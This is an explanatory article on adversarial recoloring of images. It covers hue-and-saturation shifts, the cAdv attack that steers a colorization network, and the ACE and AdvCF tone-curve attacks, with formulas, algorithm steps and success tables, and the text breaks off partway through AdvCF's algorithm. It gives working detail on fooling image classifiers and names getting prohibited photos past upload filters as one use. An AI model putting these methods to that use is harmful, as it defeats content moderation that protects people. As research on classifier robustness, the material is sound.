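# Adversarial recoloring of images: colorization-network and photo-filter attacks on classifiers

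## What adversarial recoloring is and how it is tested

Adversarial recoloring changes an image's colors so that an image classifier mislabels it while a person still sees the same object. The recolored image is a kind of adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model err. Most research on adversarial examples has dealt with changes too small to notice. A recoloring can be large and easy to see, and the usual ways of measuring adversarial examples and defending against them are poorly suited to it.

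### Classifiers, logits and pixel distance

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image, written together as $x$, and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network first computes a raw score for each class, the logit, written $Z(x)_i$ for class $i$. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, which people read as probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

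Here $K$ is the number of classes. The classifier's answer is the class with the largest $p_i$, which is also the class with the largest logit. If the logits for a cat photo are 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for fox, softmax gives about 87 percent for cat and 12 percent for dog.

An untargeted attack on this photo succeeds when any other logit exceeds the cat's, while a targeted attack must give one chosen class, such as fox, the highest logit. A white-box attacker can use the model's gradients, which show how the scores respond to a small change in each pixel. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, or makes the image against a substitute model and hopes that it also fools the target model, which is called transfer. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of originally correctly labeled images that the model gets wrong after the attack or, for a targeted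 attack, assigns to the chosen class.

To keep the change hidden, most attacks cap the distance between the original $x$ and the altered image $x'$. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the standard family of distances:

$$\|x-x'\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |x_i-x'_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

The index $i$ runs over all the color values in the image. With $p=2$ this is ordinary Euclidean distance. As $p$ grows without limit, the distance approaches the largest change to any single value, which is called the L-infinity distance. An Lp bound limits the distance to at most some small number $\varepsilon$. For photographs, a common L-infinity bound is 4 steps on the 0-to-255 scale of a color channel.

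Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that no Lp distance matches human judgment perfectly. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that shifting an image sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a viewer but, for most images, is a large change under any Lp distance. The mismatch is even greater for changes in color.

### One pixel in three color spaces

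A screen image stores each pixel as three numbers for red, green and blue (RGB), so a strong red might be (200, 40, 40). The HSV color space describes a pixel by hue, saturation and value. Hue is the position on the color wheel, from red at 0 through green and blue and back to red at 1. Saturation runs from 0 (gray) to 1 (most colorful), and value is the largest of the three RGB numbers. CIELAB, a space modeled on human vision, has one lightness channel, L, and two color channels, a (green to red) and b (blue to yellow).

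| | RGB | Hue, saturation, value | CIELAB: L, a, b (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pixel | 200, 40, 40 | 0, 0.80, 0.78 | 44, 61, 41 |
| After a third of a turn in hue | 40, 200, 40 | 0.33, 0.80, 0.78 | 71, −68, 63 |

The hue shift turns the pixel green and changes its red and green channels by 160 steps each, forty times the cap of 4. Applying this shift to every pixel of a red car puts the image far outside any commonly used Lp bound, but the outline, wheels and windows stay in place, and anyone would still call it a car.

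The choice of color space matters too. In the example, HSV value stays at 0.78 while CIELAB lightness rises from 44 to 71, so an edit that preserves value can still make an object look much lighter. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) reports that the recoloring attack ReColorAdv uses CIELUV because RGB is not perceptually uniform (equal numerical steps do not look equally large). *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) describes cAdv, an attack that keeps the CIELAB lightness channel and uses a colorization network to fill in the other two.

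### The hue-and-saturation shift of 2018

The starting point for all of these attacks is much cruder. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, reasoned from what psychologists call shape bias: people name objects by shape more than by color, so a classifier ought to cope with an object in the wrong color. Recoloring each pixel at random would leave visible noise. They therefore shifted the whole image by the same amount:

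$$x'_H = (x_H+\delta_H) \bmod 1, \qquad x'_S = \mathrm{clip}(x_S+\delta_S,\,0,\,1), \qquad x'_V = x_V$$

The subscripts mark the hue, saturation and value of the image, and $\delta_H$ and $\delta_S$ are single numbers. "Mod 1" wraps the hue around the color wheel, and "clip" keeps the saturation between 0 and 1. The attack uses no gradients. It draws $\delta_H$ at random from the whole wheel and $\delta_S$ from an interval that starts at zero and widens with every failed try, so it tends to find small saturation changes before large ones. It stops when the label changes or after 1,000 tries.

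The test used CIFAR-10, a set of thumbnail images in ten classes such as horse, ship and truck. The attack cut the accuracy of VGG16, a standard network, from 93.6 percent to 5.7 percent, a success rate of about 94 percent. Even targeted attacks worked 35.4 percent of the time, a high rate for a search over two numbers.

Hosseini and Poovendran called the images natural-looking but reported no test with people. Bhattad and colleagues thought that people spot these images easily and that the method does not scale to complex datasets.

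### Unsuspicious instead of indistinguishable

The argument that an attack is worth studying even when people can spot the change comes largely from Gilmer and colleagues. They sorted attackers by what the situation allows: only undetectable changes, any change that preserves the content, any input that looks real, or any input at all. They then looked for a real product or service where the attacker needed the change to be undetectable, and found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match, for instance, has to get past an automatic copyright detector, but the viewers want to see the match and will tolerate odd cropping. Subtlety is not required, though it can help an attacker by making the attack deniable or letting it run longer before anyone notices.

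Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) argue in *Adversarial Image Color Transformations in Explicit Color Filter Space* that people see the altered image without the original beside it. If an attack turns a red car green, a viewer who never saw the original has no reason to be suspicious. On this view, the image only has to look unsuspicious, so the attack does not need an Lp bound. An attack without such a bound is called an unrestricted attack.

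The bound also lets researchers safely assume that an altered image within a few color steps of a labeled photo keeps the same label. Without the bound, a person has to check. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) includes this check in the rules of a contest in which defenders submit classifiers that distinguish birds from bicycles and attackers may submit any image. An attack counts only if all the human judges agree on what the image shows and the classifier confidently gives the other answer.

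### Three conditions, each with its own test

A formal definition published in 2025 requires three things of an unrestricted adversarial example. People still give the altered image its original label. The model gives it a wrong one. And people's ratings of how "modified" the images look barely move between untouched photos and altered ones. In symbols, with $h$ for the label that people give, $F$ for the classifier's label, and $\mu$ for the average rating:

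$$h(x')=h(x), \qquad F(x')\neq h(x), \qquad |\mu_{\text{real}}-\mu_{\text{altered}}|\le\Delta$$

The tolerance $\Delta$ is a choice; the human ratings that accompany the definition use 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

An image can meet any two of these conditions and fail the third. A faint warm tint keeps the label and looks real but doesn't fool the classifier. A horse recolored in luminous green fools the classifier and is still recognizable as a horse, but the image has obviously been altered. A recolored lemon may look real and change the classifier's output to "lime", but if people now also call it a lime, the label has changed and the classifier is correct.

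An attack success rate comes from running the model and shows only whether the model errs. Checking whether the label survives requires people to name the object. Suspicion takes a different experiment, in which people rate a mixture of real and altered images without knowing which is which. The test has to show that the gap between the two groups is smaller than $\Delta$, because failing to find a difference does not establish that they look alike. Because $\mu$ is an average, an attack could still pass if a few of its images look absurd. Hosseini and Poovendran's 2018 definition required that the label survive and the model err, but left readers to judge suspicion by eye.

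### Losses, gradients and the min-max objective

Random search is adequate for two numbers. Attacks with more settings to adjust mostly follow gradients, and for that they need a loss, a single number that measures how close the model is to the error the attacker wants. The common choice is the cross-entropy of the true label $y$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters:

$$L(\theta,x,y) = -\log p_y$$

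For the cat photo above, the loss is about 0.14, and it grows as the probability of "cat" shrinks. An untargeted attack tries to increase the loss, while a targeted attack replaces $y$ with the target class $t$ and tries to reduce it.

The alternative is the margin loss, which Carlini and Wagner introduced for targeted attacks. Zhao and colleagues use the untargeted form:

$$L_{\text{CW}}(x',y) = \max\Big(Z(x')_y - \max_{i\neq y} Z(x')_i,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

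The attacker minimizes this quantity. The inner difference is the true class's lead over its closest rival, which is 2 for the cat photo, and the model is wrong when it drops below zero. The attack keeps trying to increase the wrong class's lead until it reaches $\kappa \ge 0$. The targeted form instead uses $\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t$ as the inner difference, which is the lead of the strongest other class over the target class $t$.

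The margin loss uses logits because softmax flattens out when a model is very sure of its answer, and the gradient of the cross-entropy nearly vanishes. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial one. Their attack weighs the loss against the size of the change, and no single weight suits gradients that differ this much. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) adds that with $\kappa=0$ the loss is zero once the attack has succeeded, so the rest of the search can focus on making the change smaller. Recoloring attacks use both losses. cAdv lowers the cross-entropy of a target class, while Zhao and colleagues' AdvCF, which adjusts the tone curves of a photo filter, lowers the margin loss.

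Projected gradient descent is the standard way to follow a loss while staying inside a limit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{k},y)\big)\Big)$$

where $x^k$ is the image after $k$ steps, $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, and $\alpha$ is the step size. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes, and $\Pi$ moves the image back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step has left that set. For an L-infinity bound this just means clipping each color value.

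The same authors put attack and defense into one formula, the min-max objective of adversarial training:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of images $x$ with their labels $y$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it, and $\delta$ is the change to the image. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the worst allowed change to each image. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts $\theta$ to make the loss low even in those worst cases. For color attacks, $c_\phi(x)$, the photo after an edit $c$ with settings $\phi$, replaces $x+\delta$, and the maximum is taken over a permitted range of settings. Pixel values can then change a lot while the settings stay within limits.

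Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and kept reaching nearly the same loss. This is decent evidence that the search works for L-infinity bounds on small images, but not that it works for the settings of a color filter. Robust accuracy, the accuracy on images altered by a stated attack with stated settings, is therefore always optimistic, because a better search could only lower it. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 published defenses that turned out weaker than first reported once somebody attacked them properly.

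Adversarial training also does not protect a network against changes outside $\mathcal{S}$. Hosseini and Poovendran tested their color shifts on the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained to resist small pixel changes. Its accuracy fell from 87.3 percent to 8.4 percent, hardly better than that of the undefended VGG16.

### Attackers and accidents

Brown and colleagues wanted classifiers that never make confident mistakes because that would protect against both deliberate attacks and accidents. Recoloring research can likewise test a system's security or find the worst cases of ordinary color changes, such as warm presets, faded filters and incorrect white balance. Good evidence for one of these purposes can be nearly useless for the other.

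A security claim about recoloring must specify what the attacker can alter, what they know about the model, who will look at the image, and why they would choose recoloring over something easier. On the last point, Gilmer and colleagues note that the literature's favorite example is a subtly altered stop sign, though knocking the sign over always works and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Recoloring makes more sense for someone trying to get a particular prohibited photo past an upload filter, where it hardly matters whether the picture looks edited.

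Ordinary edits involve no attacker, so questions about gradients and secrecy don't apply. It also matters little whether an edit looks suspicious, since a sepia photo is obviously modified and a classifier should still find the dog in it. The important questions are whether people really use the settings that the search explores, and how often the model fails on them. The 2018 experiment contains a rough version of both measurements. With up to 1,000 tries per image, the attack fooled VGG16 on about 94 percent of the images it had labeled correctly. A single random hue shift, which is closer to what might happen by chance, fooled it on a little over 14 percent.

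Whether a defense is worthwhile also depends on the purpose. Hosseini and Poovendran retrained VGG16 on randomly color-shifted images, which raised its accuracy under their attack from 5.7 to 69.1 percent but lowered its accuracy on untouched images from 93.6 to 89.9 percent. At those rates, the retrained network is more accurate overall once attacks make up more than about 5.5 percent of its inputs. A photo archive that nobody is attacking would lose 3.7 percentage points of accuracy on its unedited pictures, and would have to measure separately whether accuracy improved on the edited ones.

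## Recoloring an image by steering a colorization network

The hue-and-saturation attack of 2018 shifted every color in an image by the same amount. To make an umbrella purple and leave the gray road below it unchanged, an attacker needs a tool that colors whole objects. Bhattad and colleagues used a neural network that other researchers had trained to colorize black-and-white photographs. Their attack, cAdv, adjusts the network's inputs until the new colors make a classifier output a class the attacker chose.

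### The colorization network

*Real-Time User-Guided Image Colorization with Learned Deep Priors* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) describes a network for coloring old photos in which the user clicks on a few points and picks a color for each. For every pixel, the network takes the lightness, two color-hint values and a mask value. The hint values are the CIELAB $a$ and $b$ that the user picked for that point, or zeros if the user picked nothing. The mask is 1 where there is a hint and 0 elsewhere, which distinguishes a pixel with no hint from one the user wants gray, since gray also has $a=b=0$. The network outputs new $a$ and $b$ values for each pixel, which are combined with the original lightness to make a full color image.

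Zhang and colleagues trained the network on 1.3 million photos from ImageNet, a labeled collection that covers 1,000 classes. They split each photo into lightness and color, then gave the network the lightness of the whole photo and, in place of human clicks, the average color of a few small patches. The training penalized any difference between the network's colors and the real ones. For one photo in a hundred, the network received all the real colors so that it would learn to copy a complete set of hints.

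The network learned from photos to color smoothly and to stop at the edges of objects; no built-in rule forces it to do either. Zhang and colleagues note that color in natural images almost never changes without a change in lightness, so a network trained on enough of them puts its color boundaries at lightness edges and spreads a color hint over the area between them. In a toy test, one colored point in the middle of a gray square on a black background filled the square. But the results are not reliable. When the researchers placed a red and a blue point inside the same square, the network drew a crooked boundary between them where there was no lightness edge, and in one photo the color for a pair of jeans leaked into the background.

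Bhattad and colleagues hoped that a network with this training would keep the colors natural while the attack made them adversarial. Earlier work by Zhang and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this. They showed people a real photo and a colorized one for a second each and asked which was fake. People chose wrongly only 18.6 percent of the time when the network had no hints, and 30.0 percent when a novice had spent a minute adding them. With perfect colorization, they would choose wrongly 50 percent of the time. The network also follows absurd hints, and it turned an actor's face green when given three green points on it. Whether the colors look natural therefore depends partly on who sets the hints, and in cAdv the attacker sets them.

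### Changing the weights or changing the hints

The colorization network and the classifier are both differentiable, so a white-box attacker can chain them together and compute how the classifier's loss responds to any number inside the colorization network or at its input. Write $C$ for the colorization network, $\theta$ for its weights, $X_L$ for the lightness channel, $X_{ab}$ for the hints and $M$ for the mask. The recolored image is

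$$x' = \mathrm{RGB}\big(X_L,\; C(X_L, X_{ab}, M;\theta)\big)$$

where RGB stands for the conversion back to ordinary screen colors. Bhattad and colleagues tried two ways to lower the cross-entropy of the target class $t$. They could retrain the weights,

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; -\log p_t(x')$$

or leave the weights alone and adjust the hints and the mask together:

$$(X_{ab}^*, M^*) = \arg\min_{X_{ab},\,M}\; -\log p_t(x')$$

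Retraining the weights fools the classifier easily but gives the image unrealistic tints, because the formula rewards only the target class. The weights $\theta$ store what the network has learned about plausible colors, and the attack can overwrite them. After some steps, the network stops giving a road realistic colors and produces whatever colors raise the target class's score.

With fixed weights, every color still has to pass through a network that spreads hints along edges and fills in the rest based on its training. Bhattad and colleagues got much more natural images this way and developed this version further. It doesn't penalize the size of the change or set a hard limit on any color. Because the attack uses gradient steps, it has to treat the mask as ordinary numbers instead of strict zeros and ones, which lets it strengthen or weaken a hint gradually.

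### Deciding which colors to keep

An attack on the hints could still turn the road green. Bhattad and colleagues reasoned that people expect a road to be a certain color but don't expect this of an umbrella, so the attack should recolor the umbrella rather than the road. Before the optimization starts, cAdv automatically selects which parts of the image to recolor.

To remove speckle, the attack first smooths the $a$ and $b$ channels of the original photo with a Gaussian filter, a weighted average over neighboring pixels, with a standard deviation of 3. It then sorts the pixels into 8 groups of similar color with k-means clustering, which assigns each pixel to the nearest group average, recomputes the averages, and repeats until they settle. The grouping ignores position, so a gray road and a gray coat can land in the same group, and a striped umbrella may be split across several.

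The next step measures how sure the colorization network is about each group. Zhang and colleagues had given their network a side branch that suggests colors to the user. It divides the range of possible $a$ and $b$ values into 313 bins and predicts, for each pixel, a probability $q_i$ for every bin. The entropy of this prediction is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{313} q_i \ln q_i$$

The entropy is zero when one bin has all the probability and reaches its maximum, about 5.7, when all the bins are equally likely. For example, if the network gives a pixel on the road a 90 percent chance of being neutral gray and 5 percent each for a bluish and a brownish gray, the entropy is about 0.39. If it gives a pixel on the umbrella a 20 percent chance for each of five colors, the entropy is about 1.61. Averaging the entropy over a group's pixels gives one number for the group.

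Finally, cAdv takes its hints from the $k$ groups with the lowest entropy. Each hint holds the original photo's color at that point. The road gets gray hints and starts out gray, while the umbrella gets none, so the network and the attack determine its color. With $k=1$, only the group with the most predictable color gets hints. With larger values of $k$, hints cover more of the picture and leave less room for new colors. The optimization then changes the hints, so the road will probably stay close to gray, but this isn't guaranteed.

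Entropy is a reasonable stand-in for what people expect, but it comes from the statistics of photographs. *Colorful Image Colorization* (Zhang, Isola and Efros, 2016) found that dull colors are orders of magnitude more common than saturated ones among ImageNet pixels, because of backgrounds such as clouds, pavement, dirt and walls. It therefore makes sense that a road gets low entropy. The measure will do worse on things whose color matters to people but varies a lot across photos. A network may be quite unsure about the colors of a flag, while a viewer who knows the flag would notice a change at once.

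### Settings and the number of hints

Bhattad and colleagues settled on 50 hints from the 4 groups with the lowest entropy out of 8 ($k=4$). They optimized the hints and mask with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable, at a learning rate of 0.0001. The attack stops once the classifier outputs the target class and its confidence changes by no more than 0.05 from one step to the next. With steps this small, the confidence may already be changing that slowly when the label flips, so the attack may stop before the classifier is very confident in the wrong answer.

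The number of hints hardly affects whether the attack works, but it does change how the image looks. On ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, the attack succeeded 99.78 percent of the time with either 25 or 50 hints, and 99.44 percent of the time with 100. With too few hints, the network has little information about the original colors and may give parts of the scene unexpected ones.

Too many hints cause a different problem, which is that the images look unrealistic, as cAdv's did at 500 hints. In ordinary colorization, more hints help. Zhang and colleagues found that the output kept getting closer to the original photo as they revealed up to 500 random points. In cAdv, the hints pull toward the original colors while the loss pulls toward the target class. When hints cover much of the picture, the attack has few places left where it can change the color smoothly, and it has to work against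 its own hints.

### Success against three classifiers

With $k=4$ and full access to gradients, the targeted attack succeeded almost every time on three standard ImageNet classifiers:

| Classifier | Targeted white-box success |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.78% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.83% |
| VGG-19 | 100.00% |

Other tables in the same paper give 99.83 percent for ResNet-50, a negligible difference. The 2018 color shift did far worse on targeted attacks, even on the much easier CIFAR-10 images, probably mostly because its search was so much smaller. It adjusts only two numbers for the whole image, while cAdv can adjust two hint values and a mask value for every pixel, about 150,000 numbers for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, using gradients to determine which way to move each one. Near-perfect success is expected from such a search, and it is weak evidence of how natural the images look or how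 well they would fool a classifier whose gradients the attacker cannot see.

The images came from only ten of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. This matters little for the success rate, which has hardly any room to vary, but it could matter for how much the colors have to change. An attack may need a much larger change if the classifier recognizes an object by its outline than if it relies partly on color, and ten classes are too few to show how widely the required change varies. Bhattad and colleagues asked people to judge the images, but Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, found that neither this nor any other earlier human study of unrestricted attacks offered statistically significant insights.

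The method works on more than one type of classifier and with more than one colorization network. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, Sahay applied it to classifiers that process an image as a sequence of patches, and also used a newer colorization network. The color changes were again smooth, and the success rates were 90 to 93 percent.

### Changing a word in an image caption

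Bhattad and colleagues also tried cAdv on a captioning model, which describes an image in a sentence, word by word. They aimed for a caption with "dog" as its second word. In captions that begin with "a man" or "a car", this replaces the subject, and the model writes the rest of the sentence to fit.

For this test they gave the network all the color hints at the start instead of 50, so it began with a near copy of the photo. Zhang and colleagues' measurement of the network's accuracy with complete hints corresponds to a typical error of about 3 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Starting with all the hints seems inconsistent with the finding that 500 were too many for the attack on classifiers.

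The captioning results are examples without a success rate. They show that recoloring can change a chosen word in some captions, but not how often it fails or how much recoloring it takes. A captioning model is arguably harder to attack than a classifier, because the attack has to change one word at a particular place in a sentence rather than a single label.

### Why the colors fool a classifier

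The tints that made the weight-changing version useless as a disguise varied with the target class. The attack added green when the target was "golf cart" and blue when it was "tench", a freshwater fish. Bhattad and colleagues hypothesized that classifiers link certain classes with the colors that usually appear in their photos, such as the green of the grass around a golf cart or the blue of the water around a fish, and that color affects classification more than people had thought.

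The golf cart fits the hypothesis well, but the tench is harder to explain. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built classifiers that use only small patches of an image, so it is possible to see which patches count as evidence for a class. For the tench, the strongest evidence was often fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers like to be photographed holding up their catch. If the background is usually green, it is not clear why the attack should add blue. Different networks may rely on different photos, or the blue may work for a reason unrelated to water. The patch classifiers still support the general idea that color can mislead, since one of them labeled a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple because of a green cucumber at the top of the picture. One could test the hypothesis directly by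 tinting unrelated photos green by hand, without any gradients, and checking whether the golf-cart score rises.

Another clue is that cAdv can create color edges without matching lightness edges, because it leaves the lightness channel unchanged. An orange blob painted on a plain white wall would have such an edge. These edges are rare in natural photos, according to Zhang and colleagues, so a classifier will have seen few of them in training. Bhattad and colleagues proposed that this unfamiliar pattern contributes to the errors. The claim that such edges are rare is well founded, but their effect on the classifier is again a guess. Unfamiliar edges could explain why a classifier becomes unreliable, but not, on their own, why it gives the particular answer the attacker wanted. The blobs also show that the colorization network is a limited safeguard, since a network that still colored images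 as it was trained to would have put the boundary of the orange area along an edge of the wall.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) measured how much classifiers rely on color when nobody is attacking them. They removed one kind of information at a time from images in 16 everyday categories. A standard ResNet-50 kept 92.4 percent of its accuracy in grayscale, and people kept 99.9 percent. When the images were cut into a six-by-six grid and the pieces shuffled, which destroys local shape, the network kept only 27.6 percent. Across all ImageNet classes, 94.2 percent depended more on local shape than on color, and accuracy almost vanished when only color was left.

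Accuracy falls more when the classifier has to choose among all 1,000 classes. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, report that the accuracy of a ResNet-34 fell from 73.9 to 62.4 percent on grayscale images. Wrong colors hurt this network only slightly more on average than missing colors did. Its accuracy averaged about 60 percent across nine rotations of the color wheel, with sharp drops at some angles.

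These results limit what one can conclude from cAdv about how much classifiers depend on color. A classifier for everyday photos relies on color, but much less than on shape, and it usually still labels an image correctly after a color change that wasn't chosen to fool it. cAdv succeeds nearly every time because it searches for colors that fool a particular network on a particular image. Even a modest dependence on color is enough for such a search to succeed, as the gap between one random hue shift and a thousand tries had already suggested in 2018.

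Making a classifier rely more on shape does not remove its dependence on color either. Kihara and colleagues tested a network trained partly on images with artificially replaced textures, a known way to make it favor shape, and it lost about as much accuracy under hue rotation as the ordinary one. A network adversarially trained against small pixel changes lost more than any of the other eight models tested. Kihara and colleagues think this training suppresses the use of fine texture and may make the network rely more on color instead, which would also help explain why the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues did so badly on shifted hues.

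Color can matter much more outside everyday photos. When Burgert and colleagues repeated their test on medical images, most of the classifiers lost a substantial part of their accuracy in grayscale, since the color of a tissue sample or skin lesion is often part of the diagnosis. A large color change in a medical image might also change what a doctor sees, and the attack would then violate the requirement that people still give the image its original label.

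## Optimizing the tone curves of a photo filter

cAdv leaves much of the choice of colors to a neural network, so nobody can list in advance the recolorings it might produce. A photo filter is a much simpler tool. The "curves" panel of a photo editor shows a line for each color channel that maps every input value to an output value, and the user bends the line to warm up a picture or lift its shadows. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *Adversarial Color Enhancement*, used gradients to bend these lines until a classifier made a mistake. That attack, ACE, has a penalty that discourages strong bending. Their later attack, AdvCF, appeared as a preprint the same year and in a journal in 2023, and replaces the penalty with hard limits.

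### A curve made of straight segments

Both attacks use a filter from automatic photo retouching. In *Exposure*, Hu, He and colleagues (2017) trained a network to retouch photos with a short sequence of ordinary edits, such as changes to exposure, white balance and color curves. Training a network takes gradients, so they replaced smooth curves with chains of straight segments whose slopes the network could adjust. They also wanted edits that people could understand and that worked at any resolution. Their system computed the settings from a 64-by-64-pixel copy of the photo and then applied them to the full version.

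These properties also help an attacker. A tone curve works on a photo of any size, while the colorization network in cAdv accepts only images of 224 by 224 pixels.

The filter divides a channel's input range, from 0 to 1, into $K$ equal segments and gives each segment a parameter $\theta_k$. An input $x$ in segment $k$, which runs from $(k-1)/K$ to $k/K$, becomes

$$F_\theta(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\frac{\theta_i}{\theta_{\text{sum}}}+\big(Kx-(k-1)\big)\,\frac{\theta_k}{\theta_{\text{sum}}},\qquad \theta_{\text{sum}}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\theta_i$$

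The first term sums the curve's rise over the complete segments below $x$, and the second adds its rise over the part of the current segment below $x$. Each parameter starts at $1/K$, so every segment rises by the same amount and the filter initially leaves the photo unchanged.

Suppose $K=4$ and an attack has raised the second parameter, so that $\theta=(0.25,\,1,\,0.25,\,0.25)$ and the sum is 1.75. An input of 0.3 lies a fifth of the way through the second segment. The first segment contributes $0.25/1.75\approx0.143$ and the second contributes $0.2\times1/1.75\approx0.114$, so the output is about 0.257.

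| Input | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 0.257 | 0.714 | 0.771 | 1 |

The curve maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1 whatever the parameters are, because no segment contributes at 0 and the contributions of all the segments add up to $\theta_{\text{sum}}/\theta_{\text{sum}}$ at 1. The slope within segment $k$ is $K\theta_k/\theta_{\text{sum}}$. With positive parameters, the slope is positive everywhere, so the curve rises throughout and cannot turn a channel into its negative. In the example, the slope is about 2.29 in the second segment and 0.57 in the others.

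A rising curve keeps the order of values within a channel, but it can change the hue. According to the manual of darktable, a photo-editing program, applying a non-linear curve to each RGB channel separately can shift hues because each channel may change by a different amount. The curve above can do this even when all three channels share it. It changes a brownish orange pixel with red, green and blue values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.771, 0.714 and 0.257. The hue moves from 0.11 to 0.15, toward yellow, and the saturation rises from 0.50 to 0.67. The attacks adjust the three channels independently, so they can also turn a gray pixel red or blue.

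The filter recolors each pixel without using its position, so two pixels with the same RGB values always get the same new color. It therefore can't produce the orange blobs that cAdv can paint on a plain white wall, or recolor a gray umbrella without recoloring a road of the same gray.

### ACE and its penalty

ACE looks for curves that fool the classifier while staying close to the unchanged filter:

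$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{CW}}\big(F_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\sum_{i}\Big(\theta_i-\frac{1}{K}\Big)^2$$

The first term is the margin loss, which measures how far the true class's score is above the highest score of any other class. The second term grows as the parameters move away from their starting value of $1/K$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. ACE also requires the parameters to lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, so a segment can be flat but can't slope downward.

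Zhao and colleagues chose $K=64$ and $\lambda=5$, and ran the Adam optimizer for at most 500 steps with a learning rate of 0.01. Using a separate curve for each channel gives 192 adjustable parameters, compared with about 150,000 in cAdv. In batches of 25, the attack took about 2 seconds per image.

The tests of ACE used 1,000 images with ImageNet labels from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. Each row of the table shows the network whose gradients the attack used, and each column shows the network that classified the resulting images, so the white-box results are on the diagonal.

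| Made against | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | Inception-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99.9% | 6.3% | 7.1% | 6.9% | 2.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 48.5% | 98.3% | 15.8% | 13.2% | 6.0% |
| VGG-19 | 39.5% | 11.3% | 98.5% | 10.7% | 10.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 46.5% | 18.5% | 15.2% | 98.4% | 5.6% |
| Inception-V3 | 41.1% | 16.4% | 14.9% | 12.4% | 93.2% |

With 192 parameters, ACE is nearly as successful as attacks that adjust every pixel when it has the gradients. It succeeds much less often when its images are transferred to another network. Outside the AlexNet column, the transfer rate never reaches 19 percent, even though the table counts only images on which the two networks agreed before the attack. The results for AlexNet, the oldest and simplest of the five networks, are hard to interpret. An image made against one network may exploit the same weakness in another, or AlexNet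 may just mislabel many photos after any color change of this size. Applying the curves made for one photo to a different photo would help distinguish these explanations.

A second test treated ACE as a privacy tool, which someone could use to filter a holiday photo before posting it so that software couldn't identify the setting. The test used 600 photos from 60 kinds of places that people might want to keep private. ACE fooled three scene classifiers on at least 99 percent of the photos when it had access to their gradients, and on 12 to 49 percent when it did not.

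The penalty does affect how the images look. Without it ($\lambda=0$) the colors can become unrealistic, and with a large $\lambda$ the attack fails more often. But it is a loose control, as one can see by rewriting it in terms of the slopes $s_i=K\theta_i$:

$$\lambda\sum_i\Big(\theta_i-\frac1K\Big)^2=\frac{\lambda}{K}\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_i(s_i-1)^2$$

The right-hand side is the average squared departure of the slope from 1, multiplied by $\lambda/K$, which is only 0.08 at ACE's settings. A curve that is sixteen times as steep in its lower half as in its upper half raises a value of 0.5 to 0.94 and has a penalty of about 0.06. Bending the curve this far therefore benefits the attack if it reduces the true class's lead by more than about 0.06 logits.

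The factor also shrinks as $K$ grows, so adding segments weakens the penalty unless $\lambda$ rises too. Zhao and colleagues found that the attack succeeds slightly more often as $K$ grows and attributed this to finer color adjustments. Some of the improvement may come from the weaker penalty instead.

ACE changes images less than this arithmetic suggests. Once the wrong class's lead is large enough, the margin loss stops changing and only the penalty pulls on the curves, moving them back toward the original. In images made to attack Inception-V3, the largest change to any color value averaged 46 steps out of 255.

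### AdvCF line by line

AdvCF drops the penalty and instead keeps every parameter between $1/K$ and $\epsilon/K$. Its inputs are the photo $x$, the true label $y$, the number of segments $K$, the limit $\epsilon$, a step size $\alpha$ and a number of steps $T$. In the main experiments of Zhao and colleagues, $K=64$, $\epsilon=16$, $\alpha=1$ and $T=100$. The algorithm is projected gradient descent on the curves:

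1. Set every parameter to $1/K$. The first filtered image is then the original photo.
2. Repeat the next four steps $T$ times.
3. Compute the gradient $g$ of the margin loss with respect to the parameters. This shows how the true class's lead would respond if each segment became a little steeper.
4. Divide $g$ by its Euclidean length and move the parameters against it: $\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\alpha\,g/\|g\|_2$.
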